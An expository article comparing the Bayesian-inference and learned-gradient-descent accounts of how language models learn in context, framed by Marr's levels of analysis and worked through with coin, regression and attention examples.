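# Marr's levels of analysis and the two accounts of in-context learning

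## What are in-context learning and Marr's levels of analysis?

In-context learning is the ability of a trained language model to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. OpenAI researchers made this ability widely known in 2020 with GPT-3. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple example. The prompt contains the lines "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", followed by the unfinished line "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 assigns its highest probability to "Polish", although the prompt contains no instruction to give a nationality. On its own, "Marie Curie was" could just as well open a sentence about her profession or her marriage, but the two finished lines make a nationality the likely continuation.

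In most of machine learning, a model learns when training changes its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output. During in-context learning the weights don't change, a contrast that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) sums up as "learning, not training". The two finished lines change the model's prediction about Curie much as they would change the prediction of a person who had caught on to the rule, but removing them leaves the model exactly as it was before. Researchers have offered two main descriptions of what the fixed network is doing. One is that the model approximates Bayesian inference about which task the examples come from. The other is that its layers run a learning algorithm, such as gradient descent, on the examples.

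### The transformer and its training

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer updates every vector. Part of a layer's work is attention, which moves information between positions. For the token at position $i$, the layer computes a score for that position and every earlier one, converts the scores into proportions $a_{ij}$ that sum to one, and adds to the vector at $i$ the mixture

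$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, V x_j ,$$

where $x_j$ is the vector at position $j$ and $V$ is a matrix of weights. A small network then processes each vector separately. From the last vector in the top layer the model computes a probability for every possible next token.

A language model is trained to predict the next token. It receives a stretch of text, assigns a probability $p$ to the token that comes next, and incurs a penalty of $-\log p$. Training adjusts the weights to lower the average penalty over a vast body of text. The pretraining distribution is the source of that text, together with the tasks behind it. GPT-3 was not explicitly trained to learn from examples, as Xie and colleagues stress, and a prompt made of stacked examples is unusual compared with its training text. For example, in a biography, a statement that Einstein was German will probably be followed by one that he was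 a physicist, and hardly ever by one about Gandhi.

The puzzle depends on the difference between weights and activations. The weights, including $V$, are fixed once training ends. The network computes the activations, which are the vectors and the attention proportions, afresh from each prompt. Since the weights don't change, the model has to hold whatever it learns in context in the activations.

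### Bayes' rule and a coin

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hypothesis $h$ after some data $d$ have come in:

$$P(h \mid d) = \frac{P(d \mid h)\,P(h)}{P(d)} .$$

The prior $P(h)$ is the probability of the hypothesis before seeing the data. The likelihood $P(d \mid h)$ measures how well the hypothesis predicted the data, and $P(d)$ only rescales the results so they sum to one.

Take a coin whose chance of heads, $\theta$, is unknown, and let every value of $\theta$ between 0 and 1 be equally plausible at the start (a uniform prior). Ten tosses give 7 heads. The likelihood of such a run is $\theta^7(1-\theta)^3$, and since the prior is flat, the posterior distribution over $\theta$ has the same shape: a hump with its peak at 0.7 and a good deal of spread on either side. To predict the next toss, a Bayesian does not settle on the peak. She averages over all values of $\theta$, each weighted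 by its posterior probability:

$$P(\text{heads next} \mid \text{data}) = \int_0^1 \theta \, p(\theta \mid \text{data})\, d\theta = \frac{8}{12} \approx 0.67 .$$

This average is the posterior predictive. It is slightly below the observed 0.7 because the uniform prior acts like one head and one tail seen in advance, so 7 out of 10 becomes 8 out of 12. Near certainty that the coin is fair can be represented by a prior that acts like fifty heads and fifty tails, which turns the same ten tosses into 57 out of 110, or about 0.52. The order of the tosses does not affect these figures. Statisticians call data exchangeable when their probability does not depend on their order.

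The formula determines the right answer but not how to calculate it. Someone who knows the shortcut can also add one to the number of heads and two to the number of tosses, divide, and get 8/12 without having heard of an integral or a posterior.

To carry this over to a language model, put a latent task in place of the coin's bias. The latent task is the hidden rule or parameter that generated the examples in the prompt; Xie and colleagues call it a "concept", and write the posterior predictive as

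$$p(\text{output} \mid \text{prompt}) = \int p(\text{output} \mid \text{concept}, \text{prompt})\; p(\text{concept} \mid \text{prompt})\; d(\text{concept}) .$$

The line "Albert Einstein was German" is likely if the task is to give nationalities and unlikely if it is to give professions. Two such lines shift most of the probability to nationality, which makes "Polish" the likely completion. According to the Bayesian account of in-context learning, a model's in-context predictions are, or approximate, a posterior predictive distribution of this kind.

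### Regression and gradient descent

Much of the research behind the other account swaps words for numbers, because with numbers one can say precisely what a learning algorithm would predict. The prompt lists pairs $(x_1, y_1), \dots, (x_n, y_n)$ and ends with a new $x$, for which the model has to supply the $y$. Linear regression assumes that $y$ is roughly $w \cdot x$ for some coefficients $w$, and picks the coefficients that make the squared errors smallest:

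$$L(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (y_i - w \cdot x_i)^2 .$$

(Statisticians often call the coefficients "weights" too. They belong to the fitted line, and one should not confuse them with the weights of the transformer.) With few or noisy examples this fit tends to chase the noise. Ridge regression restrains it with a penalty on large coefficients, and minimises

$$L(w) + \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda \lVert w \rVert^2 ,$$

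where a larger $\lambda$ pulls the coefficients harder towards zero. Gradient descent is a way of finding a minimum step by step. It starts from some guess, works out the direction in which the error rises fastest, and moves a short distance the opposite way:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\, \nabla L(w) ,$$

with $\eta$ as the step size.

For the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 3), least squares gives $w = 8/5 = 1.6$, and ridge regression with $\lambda = 1$ gives $8/6$, about 1.33. Gradient descent on the plain squared error, starting from $w = 0$ with $\eta = 0.1$, moves to 0.8, then 1.2, 1.4 and 1.5, and approaches 1.6. It passes the ridge answer between its second and third steps, so stopping early here has much the same effect as a penalty. Ridge regression, as defined here, specifies an answer, which can be found by solving an equation directly or by taking many small steps, whereas gradient descent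 is a procedure for finding an answer.

According to the learned-algorithm account, a model's layers carry out the steps of a learning procedure on the examples in the prompt. In the simplest version, which *Context Collapse* (2026) describes, each layer performs one step of gradient descent. Engineers already use gradient descent, or a refinement of it, to adjust the transformer's weights during training. If the account is right, the trained network runs something like it again while processing a prompt, but on temporary coefficients that exist only in its activations.

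### Marr's three levels

David Marr (1945–1980) was a British neuroscientist who became known for a theory of the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in learning movements. He came to find the theory unsatisfying because, even if it was correct, it gave little help to anyone who wanted to program a mechanical arm. In the 1970s he moved to the artificial intelligence laboratory at MIT to work on vision, and he complained that research on the brain and perception described the behavior of cells and people but did not explain it.

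Marr thought a separation of questions was missing. In *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry* (1976), he and Tomaso Poggio, his main collaborator on the subject, proposed that one has to understand the nervous system at four nearly independent levels: the computation, the algorithm, the mechanisms to which the algorithm is committed, and the hardware. Marr's working paper of the same year, *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, illustrates the idea with the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies. Someone with fast digital memory, adders and multipliers would use the fast Fourier transform algorithm, while someone with a laser and photographic plates would use an optical method that works in parallel. Both methods carry out the same computation, and the theory of that computation includes nothing about lasers or memory.

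By the time he wrote *Vision*, published in 1982 after his death, Marr had reduced the four levels to three and changed his example to a supermarket cash register.

The computational level concerns what the device does and why. Despite its name, it does not describe the steps of computing. The register adds, so its theory at this level is the theory of addition. The order and grouping of the numbers do not affect the sum, and adding zero changes nothing. These facts hold in Arabic, Roman or binary notation. Marr also asked why the register should add prices instead of, say, multiplying them. He answered that addition matches what shoppers and shopkeepers expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing. The bill should not depend on the order in which the cashier receives the goods, or on whether the customer splits them into two piles and pays for each. Buying an item and returning it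 for a refund should leave the customer with nothing to pay. These conditions, he wrote, define addition, so addition is the right thing to compute.

Marr's conditions for the cash register do not quite define addition. A register that cubed the prices, summed the cubes and took the cube root would meet all of them but undercharge nearly every customer. Adding a condition, such as that a one-cent item raises any bill by one cent, closes this gap for prices in whole cents. The omission does not harm Marr's point, and even helps it. Saying that the register's outputs agree with addition gives only the "what" of a computational theory. The "why" is an argument from the demands of a task to a particular function, and one can check whether its premises suffice.

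The algorithmic level specifies how the device represents its inputs and outputs, and which procedure it uses to turn one into the other. A register might use Arabic numerals, add the digits on the right first, and carry whenever a sum exceeds 9. The choice of procedure depends on the representation, since carrying works with Arabic or binary numerals but not with Roman ones. The implementation level describes how the procedure is physically realised, in the wheels of an old register or the circuits of a newer one. A child who adds on paper from right to left may follow the same algorithm as the machine, though its physical basis is quite different.

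Marr held that the levels constrain one another only loosely and that different observations bear on different levels. The afterimage from glancing at a light bulb mostly reflects the physical machinery of the eye. But an explanation of why a line drawing of a cube seems to flip between two orientations must at least mention that the drawing has two good interpretations. Marr recommended using failures to distinguish algorithms, because algorithms that agree under easy conditions tend to fail in different ways when pushed to their limits. Evidence of this kind persuaded him and Poggio that the brain does not use their first algorithm for depth vision, which matches the images from the two eyes, so they replaced the algorithm but kept the computational theory.

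Marr considered some levels more important than others. He compared researchers who hoped to explain perception from neurons alone to someone who examines nothing but feathers to find out how birds fly. The shapes of feathers and wings make sense only once we understand aerodynamics.

Marr's levels can also be applied to artificial systems. Hamrick and Mohamed (2020), in *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning*, apply them to DQN, a DeepMind system that learned to play Atari games. At the computational level, DQN's goal is to choose actions that maximise the score. Its algorithm is Q-learning, a method for estimating how much future reward each action will bring, and its implementation includes a particular neural network. Hamrick and Mohamed point out that if a critic objects that DQN doesn't understand what a paddle or a ball is, the complaint could be about the goal, which rewards points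 and not knowledge of objects, or about the network, whose internal representations may be poorly suited to objects. Defending the network would not answer a complaint about the goal. They acknowledge that the parts of DQN could be sorted into levels differently.

At the top level, a language model's training objective only partly specifies the problem the model solves. "Predict the next token" does not by itself determine what an ideal predictor would do with two lines about Einstein and Gandhi, because that also depends on the environment, meaning the sort of text the predictor has to deal with. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) notes that people tend to think they know what problem such a model solves because its designers chose the objective.

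### Rational analysis

The psychologist John R. Anderson built a method around that dependence. Anderson (1988), in *The Place of Cognitive Architectures in a Rational Analysis*, credits Marr with the idea and turns it into a working assumption, that the mind at all times optimises how well behaviour is adapted. He declined to derive this from evolution, which in many cases does not optimise, and offered it as a hypothesis to judge by its predictions. Rational analysis then goes through six steps:

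1. Specify the goals of the system.
2. Build a formal model of the environment to which it is adapted.
3. Make minimal assumptions about its computational limits.
4. Derive the optimal behaviour from the first three.
5. Compare that behaviour with the evidence.
6. If the predictions fail, revise and repeat.

Human forgetting was the main example, and Chater and Oaksford (1999), in *Ten years of the rational analysis of cognition*, take it through the whole sequence. The goal of memory is to have information available when someone needs it. The environment determines the probability $p$ that an item will be useful now, given how often and how recently it was useful before. The only limit Anderson assumed was that the mind searches its memories one at a time, at a cost $C$ each. If a successful retrieval brings a gain $G$, the best policy is to stop searching once $pG < C$. If the gain is ten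 times the cost, for example, the mind should not search for items that are less than 10% likely to be useful. Facts that nobody has needed for a long time are seldom needed again, so a memory system that lets them fade works well.

The second step is the hard part. To measure $p$ directly, Anderson would have had to follow people around and note which facts they used, so he used figures on library loans and computer file use instead. He and a colleague later counted how often words recurred in *New York Times* headlines. In *Rational Analysis*, Anderson (2025) grants that most such models lack hard evidence that they describe the environments people live in, and critics of Bayesian psychology have seized on this gap. The gap is narrower for language models, because their environment is the pretraining distribution. For a commercial model, that distribution is enormous and messy, but in a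 small experiment researchers can specify it themselves.

Rational analysis has little to do with mechanism. Anderson (1991) writes in *Is human cognition adaptive?* that its predictions come from the structure of the environment and "not the assumed structure of the mind". This places it at Marr's computational level, where it explains both what the mind computes and why. Chater and Oaksford call explanation by purpose and explanation by mechanism complementary. In 1988, however, Anderson allowed that the mechanisms psychologists had proposed for memory might well exist, but maintained that the real explanation lay in the outside world. By 2025 he reported that the opposition between the two kinds of explanation had disappeared, and ACT-R, his own model of the mind's mechanisms, uses rational analysis to set the strength of its memories.

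*Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) warns that using a formalism does not commit a researcher to a level of analysis, so a claim's vocabulary is not enough to place Bayes at the top level and algorithms below. When people's behaviour fits Bayesian inference, the fit alone does not show that they apply something like Bayes' rule step by step in their heads. Similarly, "the model does Bayesian inference" might mean that its answers match a posterior predictive, or that its layers keep a list of candidate tasks and reweight them with each example. "The model does gradient descent" sounds like a claim about steps, though some of the evidence for it concerns only which answers the model gives.

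Surveys of the field tend to list the two accounts side by side without explaining how they are related. *Context Collapse* does this, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) covers in-context learning as an algorithm in one section and its statistical, Bayesian treatment in another. The claim that a cash register adds is compatible with the claim that it carries digits from right to left, because they describe it at different levels, but it conflicts with the claim that the register multiplies. Similarly, "it is Bayesian inference" and "it is gradient descent" could be answers at two levels or rival claims about in-context learning.

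## In what sense is in-context learning Bayesian inference?

The statement that in-context learning is Bayesian inference can refer to three claims of increasing strength. The weakest is that the best possible predictor, given how the model is trained, would be Bayesian. The second is that real trained models make the same predictions as this ideal predictor. The strongest is that the network internally represents a probability distribution over latent tasks and updates it as examples come in. A short proof establishes the first claim. Experiments support the second for small models on prompts that resemble their training data, but matching predictions can't establish the third.

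### Why the ideal predictor is Bayesian

Suppose we generate each training sequence by drawing a new latent task $\theta$ from a prior $p(\theta)$ and then drawing data from that task. The model receives only the data. For example, a bag might hold equal numbers of two kinds of coin, one landing heads 20% of the time and the other 80%, and each training sequence might record the tosses of one coin drawn from the bag.

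After a context $c$, the model gives probability $q(y \mid c)$ to each possible next item $y$ and incurs the penalty $-\log q(y \mid c)$ for the one that comes. Let $p(y \mid c)$ be the true frequency with which $y$ follows $c$ in the training distribution. The expected penalty after $c$ then splits into two parts:

$$\sum_y p(y \mid c)\,[-\log q(y \mid c)] \;=\; \underbrace{-\sum_y p(y \mid c) \log p(y \mid c)}_{\text{entropy}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_y p(y \mid c) \log \frac{p(y \mid c)}{q(y \mid c)}}_{\text{KL divergence}} .$$

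The entropy does not depend on the model. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, is never negative and equals zero only when $q$ and $p$ agree. The expected loss is therefore lowest when $q(y \mid c) = p(y \mid c)$.

It remains to work out what $p(y \mid c)$ is. The context leaves open which task produced it, so one has to add up over the tasks:

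$$p(y \mid c) = \int p(y \mid c, \theta)\, p(\theta \mid c)\, d\theta, \qquad p(\theta \mid c) \propto p(c \mid \theta)\, p(\theta) .$$

The first expression is the posterior predictive, and the second is Bayes' rule. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, state this result as a theorem and call it well known.

Suppose the first toss of a coin from the bag is heads. The posterior probability of the 80% coin rises from 0.5 to 0.8, so the posterior predictive probability of another head is $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68$. A predictor that assumed it had the likelier coin would predict 0.8, and its average log loss on the second toss would be 0.96 bits, compared with 0.90 for the Bayesian predictor. But counting training sequences also gives 0.68, without using Bayes' rule. Out of every 100 sequences, about 34 begin with two heads and 16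 with a head and then a tail, so a second head follows the first in 34 out of 50 cases, or 68%.

The proof assumes ideal conditions that real training can at best approach. *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (Aswadi, Ma and Wei, 2026) lists them as sufficient capacity, infinite data and perfect optimisation. If the model has too little capacity, no setting of its weights reproduces $p(y \mid c)$. With finite data, the model fits the sample it was trained on. Even if the best weights would reproduce $p(y \mid c)$, gradient descent may not reach them.

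The theorem also covers only prompts from the pretraining distribution, and anything a model does with other prompts is extrapolation. Training weights the loss on each context by how often that context occurs, so a context that never occurs contributes nothing. Two models can therefore both reach the lowest possible loss and still make completely different predictions for such a context.

The derivation doesn't mention attention, layers or any other procedure. Agarwal and colleagues call the result "architecture-agnostic" because it defines the best function without establishing whether a given network can represent or learn it. The clerk using a table and the Bayesian computing an integral reach the same minimum. In Marr's terms, this is an unusually complete theory at the computational level, since it specifies what an ideal model computes and derives the reason from the loss and the pretraining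 distribution. As a rational analysis, it leaves out only the limits on computation. *Can pretrained Transformers deliver semiparametrically efficient inference?* (2026) makes a similar distinction in its own theory, using the Bayesian view to define the target of pretraining and the algorithmic view to explain how that target can be learned.

The claim about the ideal is so general that it is true of any kind of predictor trained on such data with this loss, including predictors that turn out badly. It also assumes that there are latent tasks. This assumption is safe for exchangeable data, because de Finetti's theorem guarantees that an infinite exchangeable sequence behaves as if someone had first drawn a hidden distribution and then sampled from it. Ordinary text is not exchangeable, so a Bayesian account of language models needs a proposal about what the latent tasks are.

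### Xie and colleagues on language models

Xie and colleagues made such a proposal in 2021, which began the Bayesian account for language models. In their theory, the latent task is a concept that applies to a whole document. The writer draws a concept and then produces the text from a hidden Markov model, which moves at random through unobserved states and emits a token from each. The concept fixes the probabilities of moving between states, such as from a nationality to an occupation in a biography. To predict the later sentences of a document well, a model has to work out the concept from the earlier ones.

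They then assume that the language model fits the pretraining distribution exactly. This turns a question about networks into one about probability, namely what the posterior predictive does with a prompt that the pretraining distribution would hardly ever produce. The jumps between stacked examples, like the one from Einstein to Gandhi, are improbable under every concept. Standard theorems about Bayesian learning don't apply, because they usually assume independent observations or data from the distribution the learner expects.

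Their answer compares two quantities. The tokens inside each example carry evidence for the right concept $\theta^*$ over a wrong one $\theta$, measured by KL divergences. The awkward joins between examples can mislead, but only up to a fixed amount per example. Xie and colleagues call the right concept distinguishable if, for every wrong one,

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathrm{KL}_j(\theta^* \,\|\, \theta) \;>\; \epsilon_{\text{start}} + \epsilon_{\text{delim}} ,$$

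where $k$ is the number of tokens in an example and the two error terms bound the damage done at the start of an example and at the separator. Suppose each example supplies 3 units of evidence (in natural logarithms) and the joins can take away at most 2. At least one unit is left over, so the odds of the wrong concept fall by a factor of about 2.7 per example on average, and by a factor of about 22,000 over ten examples. Under this condition they prove that the most probable completion becomes the correct one as the number of examples grows without limit. Longer examples help, because they add evidence without adding joins. Where some concepts are too similar to distinguish, the bound on the remaining error shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/k$.

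The proof also requires that the prompt's concept be in the pretraining distribution. It assumes a perfect fit, so it doesn't show whether a transformer achieves one. To test real networks, Xie and colleagues built GINC, a synthetic dataset of 1,000 documents and about 10 million tokens, generated from five concepts. They trained transformers and LSTMs (an older type of network that reads a sequence one item at a time) on it and tested them on prompts with up to 64 examples.

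Accuracy rose with the number of examples and with their length, as the theory predicts. Additional examples did not help a transformer trained on a single concept, which left nothing to infer. Training on random transitions, which exposed the model to every possible pair of neighbouring tokens, did not produce in-context learning either. The model trained on the original five concepts also failed on prompts from other concepts. Bayesian inference would fail there too, because evidence cannot raise a prior probability of zero.

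Other results from GINC fit the account less well. With a vocabulary of 50 tokens, a 12-layer and a 16-layer transformer had the same pretraining loss on held-out text, 1.33, but in-context accuracies of 81% and 85%. An LSTM with a slightly worse loss of 1.35 scored 96%. Models with similar losses can differ in accuracy because prompts are so rare in pretraining that errors on them barely affect the average loss. Reordering the same four examples also changed accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. That alone doesn't refute the account, since the exact posterior predictive for a hidden Markov model can also depend on order. But GINC's scores measure only how often a model picked the right token, which it can do even when its probabilities are quite wrong. The scores therefore support the theory's qualitative predictions but don't show how closely a model's probabilities match the exact posterior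 predictive.

### Networks designed to output a posterior predictive

Müller, Hollmann and colleagues published *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (2021) a month after Xie and colleagues' paper. They used the same mathematics in the opposite direction, starting from a prior they chose and training a network to make predictions with it. For most priors, nobody can compute the posterior predictive exactly, and the usual approximations are slow. Their prior-data fitted networks address this long-standing practical problem.

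The method requires only a program that can generate artificial datasets from the prior. At each training step, the program draws a task and generates a small dataset from it. The network receives most of the input–output pairs and the inputs of the rest, and predicts the missing outputs under the log loss. After training on many such datasets, the network can take a real dataset and a new input and return a predictive distribution in a single pass, with no further training. Müller and colleagues prove that this loss equals the expected KL divergence between the true posterior predictive and the network's prediction, plus a constant, so any weights that give the exact posterior predictive are optimal.

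They tested the method on Gaussian processes, which are priors over smooth functions with an exact formula for the posterior predictive. The network's means and confidence intervals were nearly indistinguishable from the exact ones. When the process's settings are unknown, no exact formula exists. In that case, the network came closer to the true answer than two standard approximations and ran more than 200 times faster than the quicker one.

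For a prior-data fitted network, "Bayesian" is a specification that the designers wrote down and can check. They also point out that the network models the posterior predictive directly, "without ever instantiating the posterior". The usual methods approximate a distribution over tasks and then average over it. Training a prior-data fitted network does not involve this intermediate step, though the trained network may still perform one.

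Zhu, Oermann and Cho (2026) observe in *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* that training on one prior fixes it in the weights, so a user with different expectations has to retrain the model. They instead trained a transformer on many priors and had it read 20 small datasets from the relevant prior before the dataset of interest. In the coin example, this would mean first showing the model records from other coins in the same bag.

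### How closely trained models match

Wakayama and Suzuki (2026), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, a paper they first posted in October 2025, provide a way to measure the distance between a trained model and the ideal. They work with regression and squared error, for which the best prediction is the posterior mean, the average of the possible answers weighted by posterior probability. Let $f(x)$ be the true value, $M$ the model's prediction and $M_{\text{Bayes}}$ the posterior mean. Then

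$$\mathbb{E}\big[(M - f(x))^2\big] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(M - M_{\text{Bayes}})^2\big]}_{\text{Bayes gap}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(M_{\text{Bayes}} - f(x))^2\big]}_{\text{posterior variance}} .$$

The cross term vanishes because $M_{\text{Bayes}}$ is the average of $f(x)$ given the prompt. Better pretraining can shrink the Bayes gap. The posterior variance is the uncertainty that remains for an ideal reasoner, and only more examples in the prompt can reduce it.

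This identity holds for any bounded predictor, even one that always answers zero, so the words "provably Bayesian" depend on showing that the gap gets small. For that, Wakayama and Suzuki prove a bound. If pretraining uses $N$ prompts of $p$ examples each, the expected gap is at most of the order of

$$m^{-2\alpha/d} + \frac{m}{pN} + \frac{1}{N} ,$$

up to logarithmic factors, where $m$ is the number of features the network computes, $d$ is the dimension of one example and $\alpha$ measures how smoothly the ideal prediction varies with the prompt. The bound applies to a simplified transformer that gives every example the same attention. For ordinary attention they have no such proof. A separate theorem, which applies to the Bayesian predictor itself, shows that if prompts come from several families of tasks, the cost of not knowing the family falls exponentially with the number of examples.

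Their experiments trained a standard 12-layer GPT-2 architecture, without position information, on an equal mix of two families: linear functions of five inputs, and linear functions of the same inputs after a nonlinear transformation. The exact Bayesian answer can be computed for this mix. After training on 12.8 million prompts, the model's average gap from that answer on 1,000 new prompts was below 0.01, while the outputs were typically several units in size. After three or four examples, the model's error came close to that of a Bayesian predictor given the family in advance. In smaller training runs, a formula with both $p$ and $N$ accounted for 91% of the variation in the gap, while formulas with only one of them accounted for 3% or less.

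A harder test with three families gives a less flattering picture. With low noise, the mean squared errors were:

| Examples in prompt | Transformer | Bayesian, family unknown | Bayesian, family known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.15 | 18.03 | 4.06 |
| 3 | 1.81 | 1.74 | 1.14 |
| 5 | 0.156 | 0.109 | 0.013 |

The transformer's error follows that of the Bayesian predictor with the same information, including the steep fall. At five examples, though, the transformer's error is about 40% higher, and both errors are still well above that of the Bayesian predictor that is given the family.

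Agarwal and colleagues compared whole distributions, whereas squared error checks only one number per prediction. In one of their tasks, the network sees a random one-to-one mapping of 20 symbols onto 20 symbols, one pair at a time, and predicts the next output. There are about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ such mappings, so a network can't memorise them. A transformer with 2.7 million parameters matched the uncertainty of the exact posterior predictive to within 0.003 bits on average. On hidden Markov models whose probabilities were given at the start of the prompt, the error was 0.000075 bits at the length used in training. A feedforward network of the same size, without attention, was off by 0.4 bits.

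On the mapping task, an LSTM also came within 0.009 bits and Mamba, a recent alternative to attention, within 0.010, compared with 0.007 for a comparable transformer. On the hidden Markov models, Mamba did better than that transformer, but the LSTM failed. So networks that process a sequence in quite different ways can learn nearly the same function.

Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, computed what a Bayesian with the right family and prior would do and used it to predict a transformer's behaviour, which is a stricter test than checking agreement on familiar data. In one experiment, they trained a transformer on coins with biases of 0.2 and 0.8 and a second on coins with every bias equally likely, then gave both the same sequences from coins of the first kind. Over 256 tosses, a Bayesian who knows the bias is 0.2 or 0.8 should save 2.290 bits compared with one who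 considers every bias equally likely, and the first transformer saved 2.293 bits compared with the second.

They also trained transformers on sequences in which each symbol stood for a pair of independent variables, and then scrambled the symbols. A Bayesian predictor that is still based on the old pairs can never fully adapt. On one such test, after 1,024 symbols, it was still losing 2.299 bits per symbol relative to a predictor given the true source, and the transformer was losing 2.309. This shared error is stronger evidence that the transformer resembles the Bayesian predictor than shared success would be, because any competent method would have converged on the right answer.

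Small networks sometimes match a different Bayesian predictor from the one in the theorem. When the pairing of symbols was hidden and changed with every sequence, the ideal predictor's loss after 1,024 symbols was 0.038 bits above the minimum. Eight-layer transformers came within 0.003 bits of that. Two-layer transformers were 0.134 and 0.143 bits above the minimum, close to the 0.124 bits of a Bayesian predictor that lacks the information that the symbols stand for pairs. *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (2026) reports a related limit in a transformer with 2.8 million parameters. The network weighed whole classes of rules and matched the exact uncertainty to between 0.009 and 0.12 bits, but only where it could detect the structure in question.

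Outside the training distribution the results diverge, as expected, since the theorem imposes no constraint there. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiments on hidden Markov models, the error grew almost 400-fold, to 0.029 bits, when the sequences were two and a half times as long as in training. *Universal priors* (2026) found that, on sequences of a new length, its transformer behaved like a Bayesian who raises the likelihood to a power $\alpha$, roughly the training length divided by the test length. For a coin, an $\alpha$ of one quarter would make 280 heads in 400 tosses count like 70 in 100, which is about as much evidence as a training sequence provides.

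Zhu and colleagues found a case where a transformer departed from Bayesian inference and made better predictions. They trained it on priors with means between −8 and 8. Within that range, it closely matched a Bayesian calculation that had to infer the prior from the same datasets. Outside that range, when there were few examples of the current task, the transformer came closer to the correct answer than the calculation did. They conjecture that the transformer extrapolates to new priors, which a Bayesian method can't do if it gives them zero probability from the start.

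All these models are small, and their data came from programs that researchers wrote. Feder and Urbanke's largest model has 26 million parameters and a vocabulary of 64 symbols. Nobody can compute the exact posterior predictive for the training text of a commercial language model, so for those models the claim about behaviour rests on indirect tests, such as whether their predictions satisfy conditions that all Bayesian predictions must satisfy.

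### Whether there is a posterior inside

A predictor can match the posterior predictive without representing a posterior. Feder and Urbanke say so directly, writing, "Agreement in loss does not establish posterior computation." In the mapping task of Agarwal and colleagues, the exact Bayesian answer is to spread the probability evenly over the outputs not yet used. A program can do that by crossing symbols off a list of 20, without representing any of the $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ possible mappings. Agarwal and colleagues call a low error "strong evidence for Bayesian computation", but elsewhere in the paper they specify that their claim is about the function from inputs to outputs.

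Even if a model has a posterior, matching predictions may not be enough to identify it. Suppose one person is certain that a coin is fair, and another is certain that it has either two heads or two tails but has no idea which. Both give heads a probability of one half. Aswadi and colleagues construct a similar case in regression, where two quite different posteriors have the same mean and so give the same point prediction.

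After one toss lands heads, the first person still gives the next toss a one-half chance of heads, but the second is now sure of heads. Aswadi and colleagues use this kind of difference in a method called predictive Monte Carlo. They have the model extend a prompt at length, sampling each new item from its predictions and feeding it back in, and then estimate the latent task from the completed sequence. For a coin, the estimate is the share of heads. Repeating this many times gives a spread of estimates that approximates the posterior implied by the model's predictions. Starting from an empty prompt gives the implied prior.

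Aswadi and colleagues applied the method to a transformer trained on coins with a uniform prior. The implied prior was close to uniform, and after a prompt with 5 ones and 27 zeros the implied posterior closely followed the exact one, which is centred near 0.18. In regression, with only eight tasks in training, the method recovered the training prior, and the posterior was right for familiar prompts. On an unfamiliar prompt, the samples matched neither of the two Bayesian posteriors they computed for comparison. They don't know whether the model departed from both or the method's assumptions failed. One assumption is that the model's continuations behave like exchangeable data, at least in the long run, which is hard to verify for a trained network.

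This is stronger evidence than a match on the next item, because it tests whether a long series of predictions is consistent with one set of beliefs. But it still uses only outputs. If the clerk's table of frequencies were extended to long enough sequences, predictive Monte Carlo would recover the same prior and posterior from it, even though the table contains only counts. To find out whether a transformer holds anything more like a posterior, researchers have to examine its activations, as Agarwal and colleagues began to do.

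## In what sense does a transformer run a learning algorithm, and which one?

The learned-algorithm account is a claim about what a transformer's layers do, which the proof that an ideal predictor is Bayesian doesn't cover. Nobody designed attention to carry out a learning procedure, so the account's supporters began by showing that a transformer can carry one out.

### One attention layer as one step of gradient descent

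The simplest demonstration comes from von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*. Each example occupies one position in the prompt, where a vector holds the input $x_i$ and the output $y_i$ side by side. The last position holds the new input $x_q$, with a zero in place of the missing output. Their only change to the standard transformer was to use linear attention, which leaves out softmax, the function that normally turns the raw attention scores into proportions.

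Gradient descent on the squared error, starting from $w = 0$, reaches $w_1 = \eta \sum_i y_i x_i$ after one step. Its prediction for the new input is therefore

$$w_1 \cdot x_q = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (\eta\, y_i)\,(x_i \cdot x_q) .$$

The right-hand side has the form of linear attention. The score between the new input and example $i$ is $x_i \cdot x_q$, and the value passed on from that example is $\eta\, y_i$. A layer performs the gradient descent step if its weights produce these scores and values. For the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 3), with $\eta = 0.1$ and a new input of 3, the scores are 3 and 6, and the layer computes $0.1 \times (2 \times 3 + 3 \times 6) = 2.4$. One step of gradient descent gives $w = 0.8$, which predicts the same value, $0.8 \times 3 = 2.4$.

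More layers can take more steps, without any of them storing $w$. In the full construction, every position updates its output entry in the same way:

$$y_j \leftarrow y_j - \eta \sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i\,(x_i \cdot x_j) .$$

The first layer leaves each example with the part of its output that the first step failed to fit, here 1.2 and 1.4. The last position goes from 0 to −2.4, and the network flips the sign when it reads out the answer. A second layer does the same with the leftovers and adds $0.1 \times (1.2 \times 3 + 1.4 \times 6) = 1.2$ to the answer. The total, 3.6, matches gradient descent's prediction after its second step, when $w = 1.2$. The layers update the data, and the coefficients exist only implicitly, in the difference between the original outputs and the leftovers.

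A normal prompt puts $x_i$ and $y_i$ in separate tokens, but von Oswald and colleagues show that an earlier attention layer can copy them into one vector. The small network inside each transformer layer can also transform the inputs first. The attention layers then fit a straight line to the transformed inputs, which gives a curve in terms of the original ones.

### Two constructions with a working memory

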